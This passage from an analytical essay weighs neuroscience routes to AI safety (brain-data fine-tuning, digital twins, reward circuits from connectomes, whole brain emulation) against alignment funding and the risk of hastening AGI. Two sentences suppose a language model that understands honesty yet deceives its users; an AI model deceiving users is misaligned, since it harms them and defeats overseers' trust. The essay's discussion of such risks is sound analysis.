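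A developer would care less about single neurons than about the core, the part of the model that all the neurons share. The core needs far more data. In one mouse dataset, a was 1.13 for the part specific to each neuron but only 0.15 for the core. The core would need about 185 times the data to raise the quantity inside σ as much as doubling the data does for the neuron-specific part, since 2^(1.13/0.15) ≈ 185. But laboratories can pool recordings from many animals. With a core trained on eight mice, researchers needed only 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

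Several groups have used neural data to make image classifiers harder to fool. The survey lists accuracy gains of 9 to 37 percent on noisy, altered or adversarial images. One group used responses from about 8,000 mouse neurons, while another based the front end of its network on 102 macaque neurons. But most of these studies compared their networks with unprotected ones. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples.

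To make a fairer comparison, Mineault and colleagues ran simulations in which an already robust network stood in for the brain. They trained other networks on a simple artificial dataset and attacked them. With the smallest training set, networks trained only on labels classified 45 percent of the adversarial examples correctly. Networks that also had to match the robust network's internal activity reached 62 percent, and those with adversarial training reached 68 percent. Combining both methods added at most 1 percent, which developers could also gain by roughly doubling the computing power. In a second simulation, with small photographs, the benefit of matching shrank and then vanished as the activity became noisier, which is discouraging because real neural recordings are noisy.

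All of these tests used small classifiers, so they give no direct evidence about frontier models. Mineault and colleagues themselves see "a rather narrow *direct* path" from neural data to robust AI, though they hope that brains will suggest better algorithms. They also say researchers need to measure neurons' responses to adversarial images, because the earlier studies trained on responses to ordinary ones. Laboratories could do this fairly soon.

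An embodied digital twin would go further and model a whole animal, including its body and behaviour. Public archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural data, but in one major archive ten datasets supply more than 94 percent of the single-neuron recordings. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. If the imaging trend continues, researchers will be able to record 10 million neurons at once by 2035, compared with about 70 million in a mouse brain.

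It is less clear why such a twin would be safe, since its builders would use much the same techniques as those used to build language models. The hope is that a system that has to fit brain activity and a body, as well as behaviour, is less likely to become intelligent in a dangerous way. Researchers could test this idea long before they can model a human. They could train one virtual rat on behaviour alone and another on behaviour plus neural recordings, then compare how each acts in a situation new to both.

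### Biophysical models and other slow proposals

A detailed biophysical model combines a wiring diagram with equations for the electrical and chemical activity of each neuron. Mineault and colleagues accept that technical difficulties make this approach unattractive for the next seven years. They estimate that mapping a human connectome with electron microscopes would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion, mostly to pay people to correct the tracing. If molecular barcodes that label each neuron remove the need for correction, they think a human connectome could be within reach in under ten years for less than $1 billion. Schons's extrapolation is far higher, at about $100 billion, and neither figure includes functionalization.

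Computing is another obstacle. Existing models with 30,000 to 50,000 detailed neurons take about 500 processor-core hours to simulate one second of activity. Even at 50,000 neurons per 500 core-hours, simulating 86 billion neurons for one second would take about 860 million core-hours. Better methods might cut that to 8.6 million. As a first step towards emulation, Mineault and colleagues propose collecting every possible kind of data on the smallest suitable animal, to find out which measurements an accurate model needs. That would be useful to anyone planning an emulation but of almost no use to an AI developer.

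Another proposal is to train models on human behaviour in a wide range of psychological tasks, then express what they learn as programs that people can read. The work would concentrate on tasks where people far outperform AI, such as the ARC puzzles, which test abstract reasoning. AI systems have since largely closed that gap on the original puzzles, which illustrates how a research programme based on AI's current weaknesses can lose its purpose before it produces anything.

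Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who contributed to the survey, proposes developing AI through stages that mirror evolution, from basic movement to abstract thought. He expects the resulting systems to make mistakes that people can anticipate. But companies are unlikely to adopt the idea quickly, because they would have to rebuild their systems on different foundations.

### Byrnes's proposal to map the circuits behind social drives

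An AI system that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and so determines what the system learns to pursue. Brains also compute rewards, and developers might want to copy some of their rules. Researchers have tried to identify the brain's objectives by checking which artificial networks resemble it most, with limited success. Mineault and colleagues found that vision models' scores for resemblance to the brain had barely changed in six years. In language, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses equally well, so a close match doesn't reveal which objective the brain uses.

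Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, would instead examine the circuits that calculate rewards. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) starts from a theory that divides the brain into two systems. He thinks the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that regulates drives such as hunger, have other functions, which include determining much of what is rewarding. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, he calls these the learning and steering systems. On this theory, a person learns how to comfort a friend, but the steering system supplies the drive that makes the friend's distress matter.

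Byrnes wants researchers to understand the steering system first and the learning algorithms much later. If the learning algorithms came first, engineers might want to give AGI-capable algorithms a drive to be compassionate but not know how. He thinks neuroscience is heading toward that order. By his account, almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning system and ask how reward signals change what a brain has learned. He wants to know how the brain calculates those signals. He also expects the cortex to be easier to understand because it is fairly uniform, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of distinct circuits with specific jobs.

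This contrast explains why he favours connectomics. A map of the cortex mostly records the results of learning, as a trained language model's weights do, and neither reveals much about the learning algorithm. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the particular wiring is much of what researchers need to understand. Researchers know a lot about hunger circuits because of the interest in obesity, but they have mostly neglected circuits with no link to a well-studied disease. Cheap maps would cover those too. Benson-Tilsen, a critic of emulation, allows in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that connectomics may help on balance. But other people want to use it to make AI more capable. David Markowitz, in The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, predicts that a new institute could map decision-making circuits in several species within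 five years and use the findings to improve reasoning in language models.

Byrnes doesn't think a wiring map alone would be enough. He would like the map to include neuropeptides (chemical signals that neurons use alongside their ordinary synapses) and the receptors that detect them. He would also prefer to map human brains, because human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Once the map was finished, researchers would still have to interpret the circuits and run follow-up experiments.

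In 2023 Byrnes wrote that it was "not crazy to hope" for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of the fruit fly brain disagreed. The engineer thought even a mouse map in about ten years was somewhat optimistic, and that primate maps would take a few decades. The main bottleneck was that people still had to correct the tracing. Byrnes replied that he had called his dates possible, not likely, and that barcoding might solve the problem. A primate map before 2030 now looks very unlikely.

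### From a brain map to an AI's reward

A more modest plan starts with smaller animals. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five animals with contrasting social instincts: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms monogamous pairs), a tree shrew (which is highly territorial) and a naked mole-rat (which lives in cooperative colonies). About $50 million would go on equipment and $100 million on running costs. The team would release a pilot volume of ten cubic millimetres in the first year and a complete male mouse map by the end of the second. In the third year it would focus on labelling reward circuits, and in the fourth it would add the three other species and invite alignment researchers to search for circuits that steer behaviour.

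The price, which works out at $30 million per brain, is plausible but unproven because it depends on optical methods that have never mapped a whole mammal's brain. Marblestone and Payne, who wrote the proposal, also have a stake in it. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which pioneered the type of research organisation they propose, and Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing the barcoding technology.

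The choice of animals also raises a scientific problem. If a circuit looks different in the vole and the mouse, the difference might explain why voles form pairs, or it might just be variation between individuals, since even worms of the same age and sex vary greatly in their wiring. Researchers couldn't tell which from a map of one vole. They would have to switch the circuit off in living voles and see whether the animals stop forming pairs.

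If the circuit matters, someone has to work out its rule and rewrite it in a form that a training program can use. This could be the hardest step. A vole's circuit might respond to the smell of a partner, but a language model can't smell, so engineers would need to find the general principle and an equivalent signal in text. They would also have to copy features that ordinary AI rewards usually lack. Mineault and colleagues point out that brains combine many drives, and that many rewards lose their appeal once the animal has had enough. A reward that fades might discourage an AI system from pursuing one goal without limit, but it might also create new loopholes or make the system less useful. Engineers would have to test it in small systems before a company risked using it in a large one.

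A rough schedule might allow five years for the maps, two to four for interpretation and animal experiments, one or two for tests in AI, and one or two for adoption, for a total of nine to thirteen years. Researchers could save up to three years by starting to interpret the first mouse map while the others were still under way. The result would then arrive in six to thirteen years, which makes this mainly an investment for medium timelines. Waiting for a human map would take longer.

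Its value also depends on how companies build AGI. Byrnes expects large language models to level off before they can transform the world, and he thinks brain-like methods may be the most plausible route to AGI. If he is right, developers will have to write a reward function that shapes the system's motives from the start, and knowledge of human drives could be very valuable. If language models lead to AGI instead, they will have learned from an enormous amount of human writing before reward-based training begins, so a reward based on social drives might have much less influence.

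### Would early results arrive early enough?

Critics can object that most of these results would also come too late. A finding helps only once a developer uses it, so the estimates below, which count from the end of 2026, include a year or two for adoption. They are rough judgements about what could happen if the research goes well, not forecasts by the researchers who proposed the projects.

| Project | Earliest plausible use | Timelines in which it could help |
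|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | 1 to 2 years | Short, medium and long |
| Fine-tuning on existing brain scans | 3 to 5 years | The end of short; medium and long |
| Fine-tuning on new recordings | 5 to 8 years | Medium and long |
| Sensory digital twins for robustness | 5 to 8 years | Medium and long |
| Reward design from small-mammal maps | 6 to 13 years | Medium and long |
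| Embodied digital twins of mammals | 10 to 15 years | The end of medium; long |
| Reward design from human brain maps | More than 15 years | Long |
| Detailed biophysical model of a human brain | More than 20 years | Long |

The objection is largely correct for short timelines. Interpretability is the only project likely to matter if AGI arrives within three years, and it depends least on new neuroscience. Fine-tuning on existing scans might just finish within five years, but the evidence for it is weak. A funder confident of short timelines would have little reason to build a laboratory.

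Medium timelines give the position much more to work with. If a project takes r years to produce a result and developers take u years to adopt it, the chance that it is ready before AGI is

1 − F(r + u),

where F is the probability that AGI has arrived by then. Suppose a funder puts a 40 percent chance on AGI within five years and 35 percent on the ten years after that, spread evenly within each period. A project that needs two years in total has an 84 percent chance of being ready in time. One that needs ten years has a 42.5 percent chance, and if it slips by three years the chance falls to 32 percent. That small delay removes about a quarter of the project's expected value for safety, before counting the possibility that the research fails.

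Speed is therefore worth paying for, but the order of the work also matters. Marblestone and Payne's project plans to release data on ten cubic millimetres of tissue in its first year. If that tissue came from a mouse's hypothalamus, researchers could start interpreting steering circuits a year before the first whole-brain map was due. They would also learn early whether wiring and molecular labels are enough to work out what such a circuit does. If they weren't enough, a funder could stop before paying for the other four brains.

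## The case for spending the money on mainstream alignment instead

Even a well-planned neuroscience programme is a poor use of money if alignment researchers would achieve more with the same sum. Sceptics make this argument mainly against emulation. They expect emulation to arrive a year or more after AGI, by which time people may already have made the decisions that matter most for safety. They also doubt that an emulated person could do much that AI systems and living people couldn't do more cheaply.

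The most detailed sceptical estimate dates from 2026. Its author wrote it with help from an AI model, which produced most of the supporting calculations about chips, microscopes and laboratory costs. One reader replied, agreeing that emulation is a bad investment against AI risk but complaining that almost nobody was reading the argument, so few outsiders have probably checked the numbers. The arithmetic mostly holds up, but several of the inputs are guesses, and changing them changes the answer a lot.

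### How long emulation would take after AGI

Even if a highly capable AI appeared tomorrow and its owners put it to work on brain emulation, the slow laboratory work would remain, and much of it has to be done in sequence.

Functionalization would come first. If molecular simulations could replace most experiments, the AI might need only two batches of lab-grown neurons, one to derive the rules and one to check them. That would take three to six months, since each batch has to mature. Otherwise it might need three or four batches and up to a year. It would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse and compare the emulation with living mice, which would take another two to four months. The human scan would take another two to four months after that.

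These stages would take 7 to 20 months in total, or perhaps six months with some overlap, about $10 billion of equipment and no failures. Failures are likely, though. If the scan missed an important molecule, the team would have to repeat it, and because scanning destroys the brain, they would want to discover the mistake in a mouse. A cautious team might also try monkeys before a person, since behaviour over long periods is especially hard to check.

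The scanning stage depends on a microscope that nobody has built. The best expansion microscopy that can resolve dense wiring would take about 900,000 microscope-years to scan a human brain. Another type of microscope is 56 times faster but not yet sharp enough. A microscope with the speed of the second and the sharpness of the first would reduce the work to about 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion, far below Dalrymple's $120 billion. Finishing in three months would then take 64,000 of these microscopes. If they prove difficult to develop, emulation will arrive even later.

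Because of this delay, the sceptics conclude that emulation could matter only if a moratorium held AI development still in the meantime.

### What an emulated person would cost to run

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and a computer running an emulation has to keep the state of each one in memory. Storing 32 bytes per synapse, which leaves room for the variables that govern learning, would take more than 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Storing some of the numbers less precisely would reduce the total to about 3.5 petabytes. These estimates are usually given in H100s, AI chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. Even at 3.5 petabytes, one emulated person would need more than 40,000 of them.

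The sceptics give a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as the central figure. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. That many chips would be enough only if the program can delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to work in a detailed brain model. Without the deletions, the cost is about $80,000 an hour.

Even that figure depends on efficient software. Most synapses are idle at any given moment, so a good program would update each one only when a signal reached it. A program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would need 400,000 to a million chips. Updating only the active synapses explains how simulating a fairly realistic brain could take no more chips than Schons's estimate for the simplest model neurons.

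Such an emulation could think perhaps five times as fast as a living person. The chips have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At five times normal speed, that gives them 20 microseconds for each step, and calculating the neurons alone takes 11. At ten times normal speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for even the neuron calculations. The older hope that emulated researchers could live through very long periods while little time passes outside therefore looks unrealistic on present hardware.

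A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. An hour of the same work from an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much, or $8,000 to $40,000, depending on the emulation's speed. The 20,000 chips it would use could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

These are present-day prices, and they matter less the later AGI arrives. Running costs are a powerful objection to emulation in the 2030s but a fairly weak one in the 2050s. If the cost of computing halved every three years, $40,000 would fall to about $160 after 24 years, slightly less than the professional charges. Engineers might also reduce the cost by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation (distillation). By one estimate, matching the brain's cognitive work takes roughly a thousandth of the computing power that a detailed simulation needs. But imitating a few seconds of someone's behaviour is much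 easier than imitating how their beliefs change over years. To learn that, the smaller network might need examples from an emulation that had run for years.

### What an emulated person would add

The sceptics also doubt that an emulated person would be trustworthy enough, compared with an AI system, to justify the high costs. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all affect how people feel, learn or remember, so small errors in an emulation's rules for plasticity could have similar effects. The emulated person might be recognisable but have an altered personality, or be in effect drunk or insane. Developers can also inspect a language model's internal activity in far more detail than anyone can inspect a living brain's, and they will have spent much longer testing language models than emulations.

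Some advocates hope to start with a faithful emulation and gradually make it superhuman. This would change a mind much more than any drug does, and the effect on its values could be harder to predict than in an AI system whose designers chose its structure. The plan would also require everyone else to refrain from improving ordinary AI, even though doing so would be cheaper and easier than improving an emulation.

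A more modest proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. The sceptics reply that language models have already learned a lot about values from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people or run experiments with them. Any useful finding about how brains compute reward would probably come years before a complete emulation.

This reply is convincing about knowledge of values but less so about motives. A language model can describe honesty accurately and still deceive its users, so a developer who has taught it what people value has not necessarily made it care. An emulated person might care if the copying preserved their motives, but nobody knows how much copying error it would take to change a personality. The sceptics put the chance that emulations would be useful at 10 percent, which seems rather low but is hard to refute.

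### From $100 million to 0.3 basis points

The sceptical estimate imagines that AGI arrives, that governments then stop further development, and that researchers use the pause to build an emulation. Money spent before AGI helps by shortening the build, though not by much, because a capable AI would redo most of the earlier work. The author guesses how many months the whole field's work would save, then credits a $100 million grant with its share:

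| AGI arrives in | Emulation spending before AGI | Grant's share | Saved by the whole field | Saved by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The shares are calculated with the grant added to the spending in the second column. A longer wait gives the field more time to produce something lasting, but it also makes the grant a smaller part of the total, and the two effects roughly cancel. The estimate uses 0.3 months, or about nine days.

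Saving nine days helps only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulation was ready. Suppose the moratorium has a constant monthly hazard h of collapsing, so that the probability of it lasting t months is exp(−ht). If the build would take T months and the grant saves d of them, the probability that the grant makes the difference is

exp(−h(T − d)) − exp(−hT) ≈ d × h × exp(−hT).

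This is the formula F(T) − F(T − d) from the insurance case, with the end of the moratorium in place of the arrival of AGI. If h is tiny, the moratorium will almost certainly outlast the build anyway. If h is large, it will almost certainly collapse long before the build is finished. The gain is greatest when h = 1/T, which means that the expected length of the moratorium equals the length of the build. At that point it is d/(eT), and for a 12-month build

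0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 percent. A real moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable hazard, so the author lowers the gain to 0.3 percent.

Two more guesses follow. There is a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful at all, and, if they would, a 10 percent chance that the world could sustain a moratorium. Together these make 1 percent. The author then supposes that having emulations before the moratorium collapsed would remove 1,000 basis points of existential risk, or ten percentage points, and calls this generous. The expected benefit of the grant is

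0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points.

Since the grant is $100 million, this equals 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. By the author's figures, a $10 million grant saves 0.15 months and achieves 1.5 basis points per billion, while a $1 billion grant saves half a month and achieves only 0.05 basis points per billion.

The figure for $10 million looks too high. If AGI were five years away, $10 million would be about 4 percent of all emulation spending. Crediting it with 4 percent of the month the field saves would give 0.4 basis points per billion. The first $10 million would reach 1.5 only if it went to projects about four times as good as the field's average. A careful funder might find such projects, but the estimate doesn't include any examples.

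### How far the guesses can move the estimate

The two 10 percent guesses have very little evidence behind them. If each could reasonably be as low as 3 percent or as high as 30, the return on $100 million, in basis points per billion, varies a hundredfold:

| Chance that emulations are useful | Moratorium 3% | Moratorium 10% | Moratorium 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
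| 30% | 0.27 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Leaders of AI companies called for slower development after the estimate appeared, which is some reason to raise the estimated chance of a moratorium, but not by much. A voluntary slowdown by companies is much weaker than a year-long worldwide halt starting around AGI. Doubling the chance to 20 percent would double the return to 0.6.

The cut from 0.9 to 0.3 percent is also rather severe. With a 12-month build, the gain is 0.3 percent only if the moratorium's expected length is just under four months or just over seven years. Any expected length in between gives a larger gain.

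The guess about months saved is easier to challenge. According to the sceptics, functionalization will be the slowest stage after AGI, and little of it can be done in advance because it needs help from near-AGI systems. But the supporting calculations put the cost of measuring how one laboratory-grown neuron changes at $30 to $100. They also suggest that a million such measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rules independently. At $100 each, those measurements would cost $100 million, the size of the grant. If the grant could buy most of the data that an AI would otherwise have to wait for, it might save three months instead of 0.3, which would raise the estimate tenfold, to 3 basis points per billion.

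There are good reasons not to count on this. If the rules depend heavily on which other neurons are nearby, researchers might need a hundred million measurements, costing $5 billion to $10 billion in total. Nobody has yet worked out the complete rules for even one type of neuron. A study of a single type would cost far less than $100 million and would help show whether the rules depend that heavily on nearby neurons.

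The estimate also leaves out late AI. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so the table of months saved stops at 20 years. People who fund emulation as insurance are paying for futures in which AGI arrives later than that. The earlier hypothetical example of a 2060 emulation gave a return of 1 basis point per billion, assuming a 20 percent chance that the emulation would work well enough and that people would use it well. With the sceptics' 10 percent instead, the return is still 0.5 basis points per billion, more than their whole estimate for the next 20 years. A funder who gives late AI a substantial probability should add the returns from both kinds of future.

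Other corrections are smaller. The estimate leaves out any harm from hastening AI, though its author thinks spending $100 million would bring AI forward by about a day. It also leaves out the benefit of having a finished emulation for longer, as does the formula in the insurance case.

The hazard model also strengthens the argument that campaigning for a halt may be a better use of the money. At the most favourable hazard, extending the moratorium by an average of nine days would help emulation as much as the $100 million grant.

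### What grantmakers pay for a basis point

A return of 0.3 basis points per billion means paying about $3.3 billion for each basis point. To judge whether that is expensive, a funder needs to know what a basis point costs in other projects. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) proposes one price at which funders should fund a project eagerly and another at which they should decline. SoGive, a charity evaluator, commissioned the work several years before it was published, so the figures are somewhat old.

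For the lower price, he asks what people trying to reduce existential risk could afford if spending all their money brought the risk to zero, and gets about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13 million. For the upper price, he imagines an emergency programme that pays 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and removes a risk of 100 percent, which gives about $3 billion per basis point. He would reject any project that costs more per basis point, because it would be too inefficient to solve the problem even if all humanity joined in. On the sceptics' central figures, a $100 million emulation grant slightly exceeds this limit, but the limit is uncertain, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion.

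NunoSempere also collects bars that other people have suggested. One is $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, which began as a gut feeling about existing grants. Its author would fund well-supported projects near $100 million per basis point. Near $1 billion, he would lean against full funding but would still pay for research and seed projects, because they might reveal something better. Small emulation studies could pass that test even if a large programme failed it.

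The grantmaker Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved implies a much laxer bar of $20 billion per basis point. That figure helps a donor choose between existential risk and global health, but it is little help in choosing among existential-risk projects. NunoSempere illustrates the difference with a pair of headphones that he would value at $6,000 or more but wouldn't pay $6,000 for, because excellent ones cost less than $500.

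### What an alignment grant buys

He estimates the price of alignment research by considering the AI safety community as a whole. He assumes that the community has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, and that it has 300 to 10,000 members, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked in the field for three to seven years so far. This gives a price of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction.

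Using middling values, about 1,700 people at $100,000 a year for four and a half years cost roughly $770 million. If they removed 14 basis points, each basis point cost about $55 million.

| Benchmark | Dollars per basis point | Basis points per billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research, most favourable inputs | $1.8 million | 560 |
| NunoSempere's price for buying eagerly | $5.4 million | 185 |
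| AI safety research, middling inputs | $55 million | 18 |
| NunoSempere's price for walking away | $3 billion | 0.33 |
| Emulation, $100 million grant | $3.3 billion | 0.3 |
| AI safety research, least favourable inputs | $1.25 billion | 0.8 |

With mid-range inputs, alignment research is about sixty times as cost-effective as emulation. Most of that advantage comes from a guess about how much risk the community has removed. Nobody has measured this reduction, and the guessed range spans a factor of 200. SoGive's editors thought the true reduction might be above that range. They also thought the community might be smaller than assumed, its members more expensive and their careers much shorter.

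The calculation also gives an average return, whereas a funder needs the marginal return. The community's most valuable members may have joined early, and the next grant may go to someone much less productive. If the next dollar achieves a tenth as much as the average dollar, the middling figure falls to 1.8 basis points per billion. That is still six times the sceptics' figure for emulation, but below the top of their range of guesses.

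$100 million would pay 200 researchers $100,000 a year each for five years. It could instead pay 100 researchers for five years and leave $50 million for computing, which would buy 25 million chip-hours at $2 each. The same amount would run one emulated person for about 104 days. Alignment researchers can also have AI assistants help run the next test immediately, without waiting for neurons to grow.

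NunoSempere cites MATS, a programme that selects and mentors new alignment researchers, as evidence that a donor can buy alignment work at a reasonable scale. He expects MATS to do at least as well as the community's average because it attracts exceptional people. A donor who chooses alignment still has to choose grants well, though. NunoSempere is less impressed by the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives a large share of its money to technical AI safety. He says it spends about an hour on each grant, and he doesn't think its record is very good.

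Alignment funding could also do harm. NunoSempere points out that people close to the AI safety community helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted imitators. His estimate counts only the benefits. He thinks interpretability has little potential for harm, and that drawing attention to AI may matter less now that everyone has noticed it. Even so, a funder who subtracts expected harm when valuing emulation should do the same for alignment.

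Alignment may not be the best alternative. Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, finds that technical safety research has considerably more money than policy work. AI companies fund much of this research, and several large funders, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy, have invited proposals for neglected directions. An extra grant may therefore pay for something that another funder would have covered. Dickens recommends talking to policymakers and drafting legislation, and he wants work on how governments could enforce a pause. Spending of this kind could add nine days to a moratorium. He admits, though, that he didn't seriously estimate how much money each area receives and that he has no background in policy.

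### Would alignment work still be useful if AI came late?

Supporters of emulation can reply that mainstream alignment research studies the systems of the 2020s. AGI that arrives in the 2050s may work quite differently, and methods for interpreting or training today's language models could be useless for it. An emulation project would lose less of its value because human brains will not have changed.

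Dickens, by contrast, thinks much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, because research needs time to mature and persuade people. Both claims can be true, since a result may need 15 years to mature but depend on a type of AI that is obsolete within 10.

If AI arrives late, the value of today's alignment work will depend heavily on the reason for the delay. If language models stop improving and some other method leads to AGI, as Byrnes expects, a good deal of that work will become obsolete. General skills would survive better than specific results. A researcher who knows how to test whether a network is deceiving its users could probably test another kind of network, whereas a fix for one model's flaws might be worthless. If AI is late because governments halt it, today's systems will still be the ones that matter when development resumes, and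 alignment researchers will have had years to study them. So a moratorium, which would give emulation its best chance, would also be very good for alignment research.

The possible loss is also limited. Suppose a funder gives late AI a 30 percent probability and would otherwise value alignment research equally in every future. Even if none of the work carried over to late AI, the grant would lose only 30 percent of its expected value. The middle figure for alignment would fall from 18 basis points per billion to 12.6, still far above every figure for emulation. The least favourable figure would fall from 0.8 to 0.56, and emulation would then be slightly ahead if the chance of a moratorium were 20 percent instead of 10.

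## The case against funding emulation because it could hasten AI

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen raises a more serious objection to emulation than the sceptics' main complaint, which is that it wastes money. He expects research aimed at full emulation to give AI developers useful partial knowledge of how the brain works long before anyone has a complete emulation, so AGI would arrive sooner without anyone being better prepared for it. But he thinks connectomics alone may help on balance.

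He thinks an emulated person could improve their own mind and then stop others from building dangerous AGI, and that this would probably be worth the risks. But he worries about the years before emulation is achieved, as others did before him. 80,000 Hours notes that data gathered for emulation could help people build neuromorphic AI, which borrows ideas from the brain without copying one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that neuromorphic AI is less safe than other kinds.

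### Why a half-finished emulation could do harm

An emulation has to get many separate things right, and some are much harder than others, so Benson-Tilsen expects progress to come in pieces. He thinks neuroscience is very unlikely to produce no brain data for the first 95 percent of the work and then all of it at once, which would give outsiders nothing to borrow until the end.

He calls the pieces partial brain emulations, a broad term. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, and so would the tools and know-how for making one. A piece has to capture something that makes human brains powerful, but it doesn't have to talk or behave like a person.

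Suppose a team working towards human brain emulation publishes a working emulation of a mouse brain. Another group could copy the mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times over, and train it for any task it chose. That group might then have a powerful AI system without human motives years before the first team could emulate a person. Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems of emulation would be quite bad for the world, and that a programme that makes progress will most likely end up in that range.

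He finds fault with several ways researchers could try to avoid hastening AI. A secret project would have to keep a lot of knowledge from leaking for many years. Copying a brain without understanding it would require something like a scanner that records every atom. An emulation without plasticity would reveal less about how brains learn, but he thinks an emulated person who stays accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model.

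The remaining option is to let machine learning fill the gaps in the biology. Training tends to find rules that work, whether or not the human brain uses them. The resulting emulation might behave like a person for thirty seconds, then gradually become unlike any human as its non-human learning rules changed it. This is a problem for the insurance case even if no AI company ever borrows from the research. It applies less to Dalrymple's plan, in which the model would learn from recordings of real neurons rather than from how well the whole emulation performs.

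Partial emulations will almost certainly come before complete ones, but it is much less clear whether AI developers would gain much from them. One reader objected that researchers can already see every activation inside a language model and still don't understand how it thinks, so brain scans may not teach them much either. The reader added that AI companies are making rapid progress without any help from brains. Benson-Tilsen answers that if an emulation could outdo existing AI, it must have some ability that existing AI lacks, and that ability will be running on a computer before the emulation is complete. This is a good answer to people who want emulations for their abilities, but it is weaker against people who want them for their motives, because they could accept an emulation no more capable than the AI systems of its time.

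He also describes cases where emulation research could be worth doing. If another group had already discovered the brain's most powerful algorithms but had not yet used them to build a dangerous AI, a crash emulation programme would reveal little new and might finish first. He would also reconsider if researchers could jump almost directly to a full emulation, if emulating electrical activity alone turned out to be easy and useful, or if AI developers found partial emulations harder to exploit than he expects. He says that he formed these opinions recently, isn't an expert in neuroscience, and hasn't searched hard for a plan that avoids the problems he raises.

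### Where Byrnes agrees and where he doesn't

Steven Byrnes, who wants to map the circuits behind human social drives, agrees with him about organisations that aim at a full human emulation. He had already argued in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that people trying to emulate a brain would learn enough about its learning algorithms to build brain-like AGI, and that somebody would presumably do so before the emulation was ready. He doesn't expect anyone to avoid this by copying a brain without understanding it, because even the fastest modern computer, he says, can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it has to simulate every transistor.

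His defence of connectomics depends on separating how an AI system learns from what it finds rewarding. Nobody can build AGI without working out how it learns, so someone will eventually do that, but developers hardly need to solve the problem of reward, which may remain unsolved unless someone deliberately funds it. He also thinks a whole-brain map would add little to what AI developers could learn about the cortex, because researchers have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex alone. The steering system, by contrast, has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and laboratories carefully describe about ten a year, so describing them all would take centuries. A map could at least show which groups to study first.

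Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can neatly separate the two problems. He argues that to know what a system's values will lead it to do, researchers have to understand the intelligence that acts on them, and especially whether the values survive when the system reflects on and changes itself. He suspects that research on rewards is safe to publish partly because it avoids these questions, and that it will fail for the same reason.

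Benson-Tilsen also distrusts grantmakers. Many researchers have claimed to be accepting slightly faster AI in exchange for progress on safety, and he thinks the results have been bad and that grantmakers failed to foresee this. He compares the funder to a buyer on a used-car lot that probably has a good car somewhere, who should go elsewhere because he can't tell which one it is. Byrnes thinks this is an overreaction, and that past failures are a reason to examine each proposal more sceptically. He pointed out that Benson-Tilsen had co-written a theoretical paper on logical induction that would fail so strict a standard. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and said the paper probably shouldn't have been published.

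Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen mainly disagree about how much sooner they would let AGI arrive in return for progress on alignment. Byrnes says he would accept an earlier arrival, but only for a large amount of progress. Benson-Tilsen gave a rough example of a trade he would refuse: shortening a thirty-year pause to twenty-eight years to raise the chance of solving alignment within ten years by 0.1 percent. He thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over twenty years away, and that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it significantly.

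Byrnes thinks there is less than a 50% chance that AGI will take more than twenty years. He also doubts that governments would police basic AI research everywhere, since he says they don't even forbid basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap. If delay fails, people will have to solve alignment with whatever research is ready, so he wants the slow work to start now. He imagines a bare-bones map of the human brain's wiring around 2040 or 2050, followed by years of interpretation.

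### How many days $100 million might cost

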